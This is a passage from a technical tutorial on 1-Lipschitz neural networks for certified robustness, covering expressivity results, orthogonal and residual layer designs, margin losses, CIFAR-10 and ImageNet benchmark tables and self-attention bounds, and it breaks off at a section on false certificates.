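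The same paper penalised the product of the norms in a two-layer MNIST network with 500 hidden units. Strengthening the penalty enlarged the certified region at first, but then stopped helping while clean accuracy kept falling. This also happened on the training images, so the network was underfitting. Adding layers helped only mildly with the spectral norm, and the ℓ∞ penalty was hard to optimise in deeper networks. A limit on expressivity would cause underfitting, but poor optimisation could too.

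Bounding two layers together can remove the lost factor of two. Each pattern of active and inactive hidden units gives a linear map, and the bound is the largest norm among these maps. For |x|, the map is 1 with only the first unit on, −1 with only the second on, and 0 with both on, so the bound is 1. A network trained with an approximation to this bound had variability above 2k along one line, more than any network with a product bound of k can have. But the method still counts patterns that never occur, and its bounds become arbitrarily loose for functions that oscillate.

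### ℓ∞ limits with many inputs

ℓ∞ limits can become more restrictive as the number of inputs grows. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) studies inputs made of d zeros and ones, with labels that depend only on the number of ones. For every such labelling rule that isn't constant, there is a dataset on which no standard Lipschitz network can certify an ℓ∞ radius above 1/(2d). A standard network here has capped weight matrices and an activation function that acts on each unit separately.

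Logical OR shows where the factor of d comes from. It is 0 for the all-zero input and 1 for each of the d inputs with a single 1. An averaging layer with weights of 1/d has ℓ∞ norm 1, but its output changes by only 1/d between these two classes. Putting the threshold halfway gives a certified radius of 1/(2d), the theorem's maximum. The largest coordinate of the input is also 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm, but it changes by 1 between the classes, so it certifies a radius of 1/2. For an MNIST image, d = 784, and the two radii are about 0.0006 and 0.5.

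The paper suggests that this result explains why standard Lipschitz networks do poorly on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white. That is plausible, but the theorem proves only that difficult datasets exist, not that MNIST is one of them.

### Euclidean limits allow a close approximation

*Limitations of the Lipschitz constant* also extends its bound to spectral norms, on the grounds that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its ℓ∞ norm. This is wrong. A column with two entries of 1 has ℓ∞ norm 1 and spectral norm √2. The extended bound is also wrong, as a network with two hidden layers, no biases and these weights shows:

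- The first matrix is the column (1, −1) divided by √2.
- The second has rows (2, 1) and (−1, 2), all divided by √5.
- The third is the row (2, 1) divided by √5.

All three matrices have spectral norm 1. For x = 1, the hidden layers hold (0.707, 0) and (0.632, 0), and the output is 0.566. For x = −1, they hold (0, 0.707) and (0.316, 0.632), and the output is again 0.566. The network therefore computes 0.566|x|, although the bound would allow no more than 0.5|x|.

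Deeper networks come much closer on a bounded interval. If the inputs from −1 to 1 lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, a ReLU layer with length-preserving weights can project every point on one side of a line through the origin onto that line and leave the other side unchanged. A large bias keeps the coordinate along the line positive so that ReLU doesn't change it, and the next layer subtracts the bias. If the line makes a small angle with the right half of the interval, the projection rotates that half by the angle and shortens it by a factor of the angle's cosine.

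With N layers and an angle of 180°/N per layer, the right half ends up on top of the left half, which never moves. The right half's length is multiplied by cos(180°/N)ᴺ, which is 0.605 for 10 layers, 0.952 for 100 and 0.995 for 1,000. With 100 layers, the output is exactly |x| on the left and 0.952|x| on the right, so the error never exceeds 0.05.

ℓ∞ limits therefore exclude even approximations to |x|, while spectral-norm limits allow them at the cost of great depth. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, write that norm-constrained ReLU networks provably cannot approximate the absolute value, and cite the ℓ∞ result. The claim is too broad, because it doesn't hold for the spectral norm. But training is unlikely to find 100 layers that each turn half of the interval through 1.8°, so engineers who train such networks may see little difference.

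### Why a gradient of length 1 forces a ReLU network to be linear

Anil and colleagues prove a theorem about networks with one output, weight matrices of spectral norm at most 1, and a monotonic activation function that acts on each unit separately and has Lipschitz constant 1. If the gradient of such a network's output with respect to its input has length 1 almost everywhere, the network computes a linear function plus a constant.

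For ReLU, the proof follows the gradient backwards through the network.

1. The gradient starts as the last layer's row of weights, whose length is at most 1. Each earlier weight matrix can only keep or reduce its length. Each ReLU layer sets the entries of inactive units to zero and leaves the others alone, so it can't lengthen the gradient either.
2. The gradient has length 1 when it reaches the input, so no layer can have shortened it.
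3. The last row of weights is the same for every input. Each hidden unit with a nonzero entry in it must therefore be active for almost every input, or the ReLU would shorten the gradient.
4. The gradient that leaves this ReLU layer is then also the same for almost every input, and so is its product with the next weight matrix. Repeating the argument layer by layer shows that the gradient at the input is constant.

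The absolute value function has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero and isn't linear, so no network of this kind can represent it exactly. The folded networks don't contradict the theorem, because their slope on the right is slightly below 1.

Functions with gradients of length 1 matter for certification. Brau and colleagues point out that in a two-class problem, a 1-Lipschitz score can never exceed the distance to the decision boundary, so a score equal to that distance gives the largest possible certificates. The gradient of this distance has length 1 almost everywhere. The theorem therefore implies that a ReLU network with these limits can achieve the largest possible certificate at every input only if its decision boundary is flat.

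### Sorting and residual layers

Anil and colleagues replace ReLU with GroupSort, an activation function that divides a layer's units into groups and sorts the values in each group. With groups of two, a case they call MaxMin, it outputs the larger and the smaller value of each pair. Sorting only reorders the values, so it preserves the length of every gradient. The theorem does not apply to GroupSort because it acts on several units at once.

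A network with MaxMin activations can represent |x| exactly. The first layer produces (x, −x)/√2, MaxMin sorts this into (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and the output row (1, −1)/√2 gives |x|. Both weight matrices have spectral norm 1. The construction also works with ℓ∞ limits if the first layer produces (x, −x) and the output row is (1, 0), which selects the larger value. MaxMin can also compute the maximum needed for logical OR, and ten layers are enough to find the largest of 784 inputs.

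Under spectral-norm limits, MaxMin and the absolute value are equally expressive as activation functions. MaxMin sorts a pair of values, which leaves their sum unchanged and replaces their difference with its absolute value. This folds the space along the line where the two values are equal.

An activation function that acts on single units can also avoid the theorem's limit if it both rises and falls. Learned spline activations, which are piecewise linear functions whose shape is fitted during training, can do this, and a single unit can learn |x|. According to Murari and colleagues, a 2022 study by Neumayer and colleagues showed that networks with these activations are as expressive as GroupSort networks.

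Residual networks can keep ReLU, because one residual layer computes

|x| = x + 2·ReLU(−x)

For positive x the second term is zero, and for negative x the result is x − 2x = −x. The general bound for a residual block, 1 plus the bound of its branch, gives 3 here. The true constant is 1, and for residual layers of this form we can prove it in advance. Murari and colleagues use layers of the form

x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b), with 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2/‖W‖²

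where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm. The absolute value is the case W = −1, b = 0 and τ = 2. Wherever the layer is differentiable, its Jacobian is I − τWᵀDW, where I is the identity matrix and D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for the others. The matrix WᵀDW is symmetric and its eigenvalues lie between 0 and ‖W‖², so those of the Jacobian lie between −1 and 1. The layer is therefore 1-Lipschitz. The general bound misses this because it allows the branch to add to the input, whereas the branch here always works against it.

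### When a family can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function

Anil and colleagues go beyond a single example and prove a general result about what sorting networks can represent. They use a version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a result about approximating continuous functions. The classical theorem often relies on adding and multiplying functions, which can make them steeper, but the maximum or minimum of two 1-Lipschitz functions is always 1-Lipschitz.

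**Restricted Stone–Weierstrass theorem.** Take a closed and bounded region with at least two points, and a family of 1-Lipschitz functions on it with one output. Suppose that

- whenever f and g belong to the family, so do max(f, g) and min(f, g);
- for any two different points x and y, and any values a and b that differ by no more than the distance between x and y, some function in the family equals a at x and b at y.

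Then the family can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output on the region to any accuracy.

To see why, let f be the target and ε the allowed error. For any two points x and y, the family contains a function that agrees with f at both. Fix x and let y vary. Each of these functions lies above f − ε in a neighbourhood of its y, and finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover the region. The maximum of the corresponding functions therefore lies above f − ε everywhere and still equals f at x. Each x gives one such maximum, which lies below f + ε in a neighbourhood of x. Finitely many of these neighbourhoods also cover the region, so the minimum of the corresponding maxima stays within ε of f everywhere.

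GroupSort networks meet both conditions. A single linear layer can match the values a and b, since the slope it needs is at most 1. We obtain max(f, g) by running the two networks side by side and sorting their outputs.

Running two networks side by side can violate a spectral-norm limit of 1, because the first layer has to send the input to both. Copying a number x to (x, x) uses the column (1, 1), whose spectral norm is √2. For Euclidean distances, the universality theorem therefore limits the Euclidean length of each row in the first layer and the sum of absolute weights in each row of later layers, both to at most 1. These limits allow the copying layer, since each of its rows has length 1. They also keep every hidden unit a 1-Lipschitz function of the input, because sorting only reorders the units' values and each later layer combines them with weights whose absolute values sum to at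 most 1.

A network under these limits can be 1-Lipschitz even if the product of its spectral norms is much larger than 1, so that product is the wrong bound to check. Brau and colleagues caution that the result doesn't immediately carry over to the ℓ2 setting of their certificate. For a network with one output, the row limits do give a Euclidean guarantee. But the theorem doesn't settle whether GroupSort networks are universal under the more common limit, a spectral norm of at most 1 in every layer.

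The difference also explains a result that seems to contradict universality. In *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, Prach and Lampert (2023) show that MaxMin and all two-segment piecewise linear activations unnecessarily restrict the functions a network can represent, even when the network has only one input. They propose the N-activation, which has slopes of 1, −1 and 1, and prove that it is more expressive.

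With the row limits, a MaxMin network can exactly represent the N-shaped function that equals x + 2 below −1, −x between −1 and 1, and x − 2 above 1, by computing max(min(x + 2, −x), x − 2). With spectral-norm limits, it can't do so on the whole line. The function's outputs at t and −t differ by 2t − 4, so the hidden values for these two inputs must stay at least that far apart in every layer. If MaxMin swaps a pair of units somewhere along the line, those hidden values end up too close together for large t. A network that represented the function could therefore never swap a pair, but without swaps it can only compute a straight line.

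This argument depends on the N shape having long ends. For all x above −3, the shape equals ||x + 1| − 2| − 1, which takes two folds. Pixel values are bounded, so the exclusion may matter less for images than for functions on the whole line.

Universality also doesn't bound the number of layers an approximation needs. *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (2019) noted that no one had yet proved that a fixed depth suffices for every Lipschitz function. According to *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020), a ReLU network without norm limits can represent any piecewise linear function of d inputs with a depth of at most log₂(d + 1), rounded up, which is 12 for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image. The 2020 paper sets out to extend such results to norm-limited GroupSort networks.

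### Residual ReLU networks are universal too

Murari and colleagues prove two universality theorems for their residual layers. Both proofs use the fact that a piecewise linear function can be written as a maximum of minima of linear pieces. If the function is 1-Lipschitz, each piece has a gradient of length at most 1. Piecewise linear 1-Lipschitz functions can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded region, so it is enough to show that the networks can represent all the piecewise linear ones.

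A residual layer can sort two numbers. With W = (−1, 1)/√2, b = 0 and τ = 2, it maps (u, v) to

(u + ReLU(v − u), v − ReLU(v − u)) = (max(u, v), min(u, v))

In the construction for the first theorem, an initial linear map computes all the pieces at once, and residual layers then take the minima and the maximum. The network's width grows with the number of pieces. The theorem requires the network as a whole to be 1-Lipschitz but doesn't limit the initial map, which makes the constraint hard to impose in training.

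The second theorem sets explicit limits on every layer and requires a width of only d + 3 for d inputs. Two units hold the numbers being compared, one holds the largest minimum so far, and d units keep a copy of the input. Linear maps between the residual layers use this copy to compute each new piece when needed. These maps can have spectral norms above 1, but they satisfy limits like those for GroupSort, so each of the three working units remains a 1-Lipschitz function of the input. The depth grows with the number of pieces and has no upper limit.

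Brau and colleagues connect the first theorem to two existing residual designs and take it as evidence that the residual term is enough for full expressivity. Murari and colleagues are more cautious. In practice, engineers cap the norm of the initial map at 1, and the theorem doesn't cover networks with that cap. Murari and colleagues suggest leaving the map's norm uncapped and penalising gradients with norm above 1 at sampled inputs. This recovers expressivity but loses the certificate, because the penalty guarantees nothing between the samples. Their second design recovers expressivity and keeps the certificate.

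### Networks with several outputs

A classifier with several classes needs a vector of scores, but the universality theorems above concern a single output. Murari and colleagues stated in 2025 that their result extends to vector-valued functions, but Brau and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that, to the best of their knowledge, the general vector case is unknown.

Murari and colleagues approximate each component of a 1-Lipschitz vector function with its own 1-Lipschitz network, then stack the networks. The stacked network can approximate the target as closely as required, but it may not be 1-Lipschitz itself. If two components both rise with slope 1 in the same direction, the output moves √2 times as far as the input. Murari and colleagues acknowledge this and leave enforcing the constraint to future work, so the question that Brau and colleagues call open is still unanswered.

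The same problem affects GroupSort. *Deep backward multistep high-order regression methods* (2026) approximates vector functions one component at a time with GroupSort networks. If each component is K-Lipschitz, the paper bounds the Euclidean Lipschitz constant of the whole vector by K times the square root of the number of outputs.

For a ten-class network whose scores are each 1-Lipschitz, this bound is √10, and the margin certificate gives a radius of M/4.47, where M is the margin. But a classifier's prediction depends only on differences between scores, and the difference between two 1-Lipschitz scores has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2, so the radius is at least M/2 for any number of classes. If the whole score vector were 1-Lipschitz, the certified radius would be M/√2. At equal margins, treating the scores separately therefore shortens the certified radius by 29%, so the missing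 theorem matters less for classifiers than for tasks that need the whole vector to be 1-Lipschitz.

### Functions that training doesn't reach

Layers that shorten gradients also make training harder. If half of the ReLU units in each layer are off and the gradient is spread evenly over the units, each layer shortens the gradient by a factor of √½, even if the weight matrices preserve its length. After 20 layers, only about a thousandth of that length is left. The network's output then barely changes in response to small changes in that input, and the early layers receive almost no gradient to learn from.

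Training can counteract this by keeping more units on, but a unit that is always on adds no nonlinearity. Anil and colleagues found that as they lowered the Lipschitz limit on norm-constrained ReLU networks, most units stayed positive and the networks lost much of their ability to represent nonlinear functions.

The weight matrices can shorten gradients as well. Spectral normalisation fixes only the largest singular value of each matrix, so directions with smaller singular values still shrink. If each matrix keeps 90% of the gradient's length, 50 layers keep 0.5% of it. Anil and colleagues prove that if a network's function has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, every weight matrix can be replaced with one whose singular values all equal 1 without changing the function. This is the theoretical case for length-preserving weights, although the proof doesn't cover functions with smaller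 gradients.

Layer-by-layer limits can make even a straight line hard to fit. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024), in *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization*, trained spectrally normalised networks to fit y = 50x under different limits on total sensitivity. A limit of 50 should be enough, because the line's slope is 50, but the error reached zero only when the limit was about 100 or higher.

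If these networks used ReLU, the factor of two may have a simple explanation. Building the line as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), whose product bound is twice its slope, requires a limit of 100. On a bounded interval, a single unit with a large enough bias stays active throughout and needs a limit of only 50. In that case, the architecture could represent the target at the lower limit, but training produced a less efficient construction.

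Kinoshita and Toyoizumi's own model fitted the line at a limit of exactly 50. The model computes the gradient of a convex function, and with one input such a gradient can never decrease. The line suits this design, but |x| decreases for negative x, so the model can't represent |x| at any limit. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi also report that invertible residual networks can't represent y = −x. A tight bound on the Lipschitz constant therefore doesn't ensure that a design can represent all the functions within that bound.

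Engineers can run the same kind of test on a planned design before using it on real data, by training it first on a straight line whose slope equals the total limit and then on an absolute value function of the same steepness. If it fails on the line, the likely causes are shrinking gradients or inefficient use of the limit. If it fits the line but not the absolute value, the first thing to change is the activation function or the layer design.

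## Building constrained networks whose predictions can be certified

The margin certificate guarantees a radius of M/(√2·L), where M is the margin and L is the Lipschitz constant. Once an engineer builds every layer so that L is at most 1, training can enlarge the radius only by enlarging the margin. The engineer therefore chooses a layer and then a loss. The best ImageNet network of this kind from January 2026 classifies 57.0% of images correctly and certifies 41.2% within an ℓ2 distance of 36/255. Such figures depend on the program that computes L, and researchers have found serious errors in published code.

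### Orthogonal layers

Most designs give each layer free parameters θ and convert them into a weight matrix W that can't stretch any vector. Ordinary gradient descent then trains θ by differentiating through the conversion. The strictest conversions produce an orthogonal matrix, a square matrix whose singular values all equal 1, so that it preserves every vector's length. Two common ones start from A = θ − θᵀ, which is skew-symmetric, meaning that transposing it only changes its sign:

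- Cayley transform: W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹
- Matrix exponential: W = exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

If θ has rows (2, 0.5) and (0, 1), then A has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0). I − A then has rows (1, −0.5) and (0.5, 1), and (I + A)⁻¹ is the same matrix divided by 1.25. Their product has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Its columns have length 1 and are perpendicular, and the Cayley transform has produced a rotation of about 53°.

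The exponential of the same A is a rotation by half a radian, but a program has to truncate its power series. Stopping after the A²/2 term gives a matrix with rows (0.875, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.875), which stretches every vector by a factor of 1.0078. Twenty such layers could stretch a change in the input by 17%, so a certificate that assumes L = 1 would be wrong.

Björck–Bowie orthogonalisation repeatedly replaces the weight matrix W with W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)), which turns each singular value σ into σ(3 − σ²)/2. If every σ starts between 0 and 2, the results lie between −1 and 1, so in exact arithmetic the layer is 1-Lipschitz after a single step. Stopping early therefore keeps this bound and only leaves some directions shrunk. For example, a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87 and 0.975 after one, two and three steps. According to the *Technical Appendix of “1-Lipschitz Layers Compared”* (2024),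 three steps are often enough during training, and engineers use more, such as 15, for the finished network.

Making convolutional layers orthogonal takes a lot of memory and computation. The Cayley transform works on a convolution after a Fourier transform turns it into a separate matrix multiplication at each spatial frequency. A layer with 256 channels and a 3-by-3 filter has about 590,000 weights, or 2.4 MB in 32-bit numbers. On a 32-by-32 grid, it needs a 256-by-256 complex matrix for each of 544 distinct frequencies, or about 285 MB. The layer also needs a forward and an inverse Fourier transform for every input, even after training.

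The exponential version, skew orthogonal convolution (SOC), avoids the Fourier transform. But its original form applies the series to each input, so every additional term also slows down the trained network.

The block reflector layer in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) uses W = I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ, which reverses the input's component in the span of θ's columns. If θ has fewer columns than rows, the matrix to invert is smaller than W. The resulting network, BRONet, still uses Fourier transforms for its convolutions.

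### Rescaled and residual layers

An exactly orthogonal matrix is not necessary for a guarantee. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, rescale the columns of θ instead:

W = θD^(−1/2)

Here D is a diagonal matrix whose i-th entry is the sum of the absolute values in row i of θᵀθ. The layer is called AOL.

The proof that W never stretches a vector takes a few lines. Let y = D^(−1/2)x, so that Wx = θy, and write m_ij for the entries of θᵀθ and d_i for those of D. Then

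‖Wx‖² = Σ m_ij y_i y_j ≤ Σ |m_ij| (y_i² + y_j²)/2 = Σ d_i y_i² = ‖x‖²

For the matrix θ above, θᵀθ has rows (4, 1) and (1, 1.25), so D has entries 5 and 2.25. Dividing θ's columns by √5 and 1.5 gives W the rows (0.894, 0.333) and (0, 0.667). Its singular values are 1 and 0.596, so W satisfies the limit but shrinks one direction by 40%. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports that such layers become nearly orthogonal by the end of training.

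Residual layers build the activation function into the constraint. The convex potential layer (CPL), from *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021), is

x − (2/‖θ‖²) · θᵀReLU(θx + b)

This is the residual layer of Murari and colleagues with the largest step that their proof allows. Setting that step requires the spectral norm ‖θ‖, which programs usually estimate by power iteration. An underestimate makes the step too large. For θ = diag(3, 1), an estimate of 2.236 instead of 3 makes the layer's factor along the first axis 1 − 2·9/5 = −2.6, so the layer more than doubles some input changes.

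The layer called SLL, from *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023), removes the need for this estimate by using AOL's diagonal matrix:

x − 2θD⁻¹ReLU(θᵀx + b)

Since θD^(−1/2) has norm at most 1, the Jacobian's eigenvalues again lie between −1 and 1. The full version also learns a positive weight for each unit, and these weights adjust D.

### Leaving orthogonality to the optimiser

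LipNeXt has no conversion inside the network. Its weight matrices start out orthogonal and each update multiplies them by another orthogonal matrix. For a weight matrix X, loss gradient G and learning rate η, one update is

1. S = (XᵀG − GᵀX)/2, which is skew-symmetric;
2. X ← X · exp(−ηS).

The updates are small, so a short series approximates the exponential well enough. Hu and colleagues stop after the squared term if the exponent's Frobenius norm is below 0.05. At that size, one update can stretch a vector by at most two parts in ten million. They replace X with the nearest orthogonal matrix at the end of each epoch to remove the accumulated error. Without this correction, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

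The order of operations matters when reimplementing the method. Hu and colleagues use a version of the Adam optimiser, which rescales each entry of the update separately and so destroys skew-symmetry. Their formula for the plain update includes the skew step, but their printed pseudocode omits it. Without that step, the exponential may not be orthogonal.

This method works on matrices, not convolution filters, so LipNeXt mixes neighbouring pixels by shifting some channels one pixel up, down, left or right. Hu and colleagues justify this with a theorem that a single-channel convolution with circular padding preserves length only if its filter has one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. The last step of their proof fails, because the weights (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) satisfy both conditions it uses and preserve length on a ring of three pixels. The theorem does hold for grids at least 2k − 1 pixels wide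 and high, where k is the filter's width. On such grids, a filter with more than one nonzero weight overlaps some shifted copy of itself in exactly one nonzero product, but preserving length requires these products to sum to zero. For a 3-by-3 filter, a 5-by-5 grid is large enough.

### The other parts of the network, and what each layer costs

A single unconstrained part invalidates the certificate. Batch normalisation can amplify changes, so *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025), a software library of 1-Lipschitz layers, replaces it with a layer that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The library also provides skip connections that average the two branches instead of adding them. Preprocessing matters too, because if a program divides pixels by 0.225 before a 1-Lipschitz network, the Lipschitz constant with respect to the original pixels is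 4.4, and every certified radius must be divided by that factor.

The costs below are in addition to those of an ordinary layer of the same size.

| Layer | Additional work in training | Additional work after training |
|---|---|---|
| Cayley | Matrix inverse; for convolutions, one per frequency | None for dense layers; Fourier transforms for convolutions |
| SOC | Several terms of the series | The same series on each input |
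| AOL | One product θᵀθ | None |
| CPL | Power iteration and a second multiplication by θ | The second multiplication |
| SLL | One product θᵀθ and a second multiplication by θ | The second multiplication |
| LipNeXt | At most five matrix multiplications per update, and one singular value decomposition per epoch | None |

"None" applies if the program computes W once after training and stores it. During training, methods that convert θ also need memory for the intermediate results of the conversion, because backpropagation runs through them.

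Implementation can considerably change how much computation these methods require. Boissin and colleagues build an explicit orthogonal filter and pass it to the standard convolution routine. On ImageNet with batches of 256, this took at most 1.13 times as long as ordinary convolution. Their version of SOC also stores its exponential once per update, so the overhead no longer depends on the batch size.

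*1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024) measured memory, speed and certified robustness for the layers then available. According to Brau and colleagues, residual terms improved performance in that comparison. They decline to name a best layer because the choice depends on the available memory and compute, the architecture and the target radius.

### Losses that produce useful margins

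Cross-entropy contains no target for the certified radius. In an unconstrained network, training can lower the loss by scaling up the scores without enlarging the radius. A 1-Lipschitz network can't do this, but plain cross-entropy still gives too much weight to images that are already certified. A certificate at radius 36/255, or 0.141, requires a margin of only 0.20. With two classes the loss is log(1 + e^(−M)), which is nearly linear at such small margins, so an image with a margin of 0.5, which already has its certificate, influences training nearly as much as one with a margin of 0.1, which doesn't. Because the scores can't change faster than the input does, widening one image's margin may narrow another's.

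The hinge loss puts the target into the objective:

max(0, √2·L·ε − M)

It is zero for every image with a certificate at radius ε, so all the pressure falls on the others. Prach and Lampert use a smoother version, cross-entropy with an offset m and a temperature t:

t · cross-entropy((scores − m·e)/t)

where e has a 1 at the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Subtracting m from the correct score means that the network needs a margin of m to achieve the loss that it would otherwise have at zero. A typical choice is m = √2·L·ε. The table gives the rate at which the two-class loss falls as the margin grows:

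| Loss | Margin 0.1 | Margin 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Offset 0.2, temperature 1 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Offset 0.2, temperature 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.002 |
| Hinge with target 0.2 | 1 | 0 |

Changing the offset alone has little effect. A low temperature concentrates training on images near the target, while a high one rewards wide margins about equally on all images. This fits Brau and colleagues' account that higher temperatures raise certified accuracy at large radii but lower clean accuracy further.

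GloRo, a method that Leino and colleagues published in 2021, builds certification into classification by adding one more class, whose score is the second-highest original score plus √2·L·ε. It trains the network with ordinary cross-entropy. The new class has the highest score exactly when the prediction has no certificate at radius ε. For top scores of 3.0 and 1.6 and L = 2, the new class scores 2.73 at ε = 0.4, so the prediction is certified. At ε = 0.5 it scores 3.01, so the prediction is not certified.

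The bound with the factor √2 can be tightened for each pair of classes. The difference between scores i and j depends on the last weight matrix only through the difference between its rows i and j. Multiplying the length of this row difference by the norms of the earlier layers gives a Lipschitz bound for the pair that is never larger than √2 times the product of all the norms.

Two later losses refine the target. EMMA, which Hu and colleagues use for LipNeXt, sets the offset according to the classes that compete with the correct one on each image. BRONet's logit annealing loss reduces the reward for widening a margin that is already well above the target, which leaves more of the network's limited capacity for other images.

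### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

All the radii below are ℓ2 lengths, so the figures are not comparable with robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255. Such an attack on a CIFAR-10 image can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74, four times the largest CIFAR-10 radius in the table. Hu and colleagues compiled the following results for networks trained without generated images:

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
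|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| SOC | 27 million | 76.3% | 62.6% | 48.7% | 36.0% |
| CPL | 236 million | 78.5% | 64.4% | 48.0% | 33.0% |
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
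| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

LiResNet is a residual network that penalises an estimate of its product bound instead of using 1-Lipschitz layers. AOL has the lowest clean accuracy and the highest certified accuracy at 108/255. A high temperature in the loss has the same effect, so the loss may explain AOL's results better than the layer does.

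The choice of layer probably matters less than it appears to in the table. Hu and colleagues reproduce results from the BRONet paper for seven designs with 59 to 83 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10 and additional images generated by a diffusion model. Certified accuracy at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. The Cayley network reached 77.7%, within a point of BRONet, whereas it is 9.2 points behind in the table above. The newer training methods, larger networks and additional data therefore seem to matter more than the formula for the weights.

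LipNeXt's larger version certifies fewer images than the smaller one at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. By contrast, *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2024) describes the best earlier certified networks as tending to underfit. Trained with generated images, a LipNeXt of 512 million parameters reached 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7%, 68.6% and 55.8% certified accuracy at the three radii.

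On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for the two radii:

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean, trained for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Clean, trained for 1 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
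| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

LipNeXt's eight-point gain at radius 1 comes from comparing a network of 2 billion parameters with one of 51 million. BRONet has no result at that radius. At 36/255, LipNeXt is 3.6 points ahead of the BRONet trained on the same kind of data, but only 0.5 points ahead of the BRONet trained with generated images. Doubling LipNeXt from 1 to 2 billion parameters added 0.9 points at 36/255 and 1.3 at radius 1.

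LipNeXt's main advantage may be that it scales to larger models. Its 1-billion-parameter version took 8.9 minutes per epoch to train on eight H100 GPUs, compared with 10.5 minutes for the 86-million-parameter BRONet. LipNeXt trains in the 16-bit format bfloat16, while BRONet's Fourier transforms require higher-precision complex numbers and LiResNet's training occasionally overflowed in 16 bits. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, widening a 32-layer LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, with no sign of levelling off. Adding depth stopped helping at 64 layers. LipNeXt is the newest image classifier that Brau and colleagues cover in their October 2026 tutorial.

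### Why self-attention has no global constant

Transformers are absent from these tables because standard self-attention can amplify a change in its input without limit. A self-attention layer takes a list of vectors, called tokens, and replaces each with a weighted average. The weights come from a softmax over dot products between tokens, so the input determines both the values being averaged and their weights.

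For example, suppose the input has three single-number tokens, 0, s and −s, and all the layer's weight matrices equal 1. The first token's dot products with all three are zero, so its output is their unweighted average, 0. If the first token rises slightly, its dot product with s rises and that with −s falls, which moves the average towards s. The output's slope with respect to the first token is 1/3 + 2s²/3. This is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100, so no finite constant bounds the slope for all inputs.

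If the inputs stay within a ball, a finite bound exists, but it is large. Luo and colleagues give one by Castin and colleagues for n tokens whose combined ℓ2 length is at most δ:

√3 · ‖W_V‖ · √(a²δ⁴(4n + 1) + n)

W_V is the matrix that produces the values to average, and a is the norm of the matrix inside the dot product. If both norms are 1, δ = 10 and there are 196 tokens, the bound for one layer is about 4,850. A margin of 1 would then certify a radius of only 0.00015, even if every other layer were 1-Lipschitz.

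One substitute replaces the dot product with the negative squared distance between tokens. In the example, the distant tokens then get weights close to zero when s is large, and the same slope stays below 1.7 for every s. Brau and colleagues note that the bound for this attention still worsens as the number of tokens grows. LipsFormer, from 2023, uses a scaled cosine similarity, which depends on the tokens' directions. It also replaces layer normalisation, which can amplify changes without limit as a token's entries become equal. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and say that these substitutes are better suited to stabilising training. LipNeXt borrows the general layout of transformers but exchanges information between positions only by shifting channels.

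### False certificates

A certificate is a theorem about real numbers, but the program that issues it has limited precision and may have bugs. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three ways to make GloRo's published code certify predictions that were not robust.

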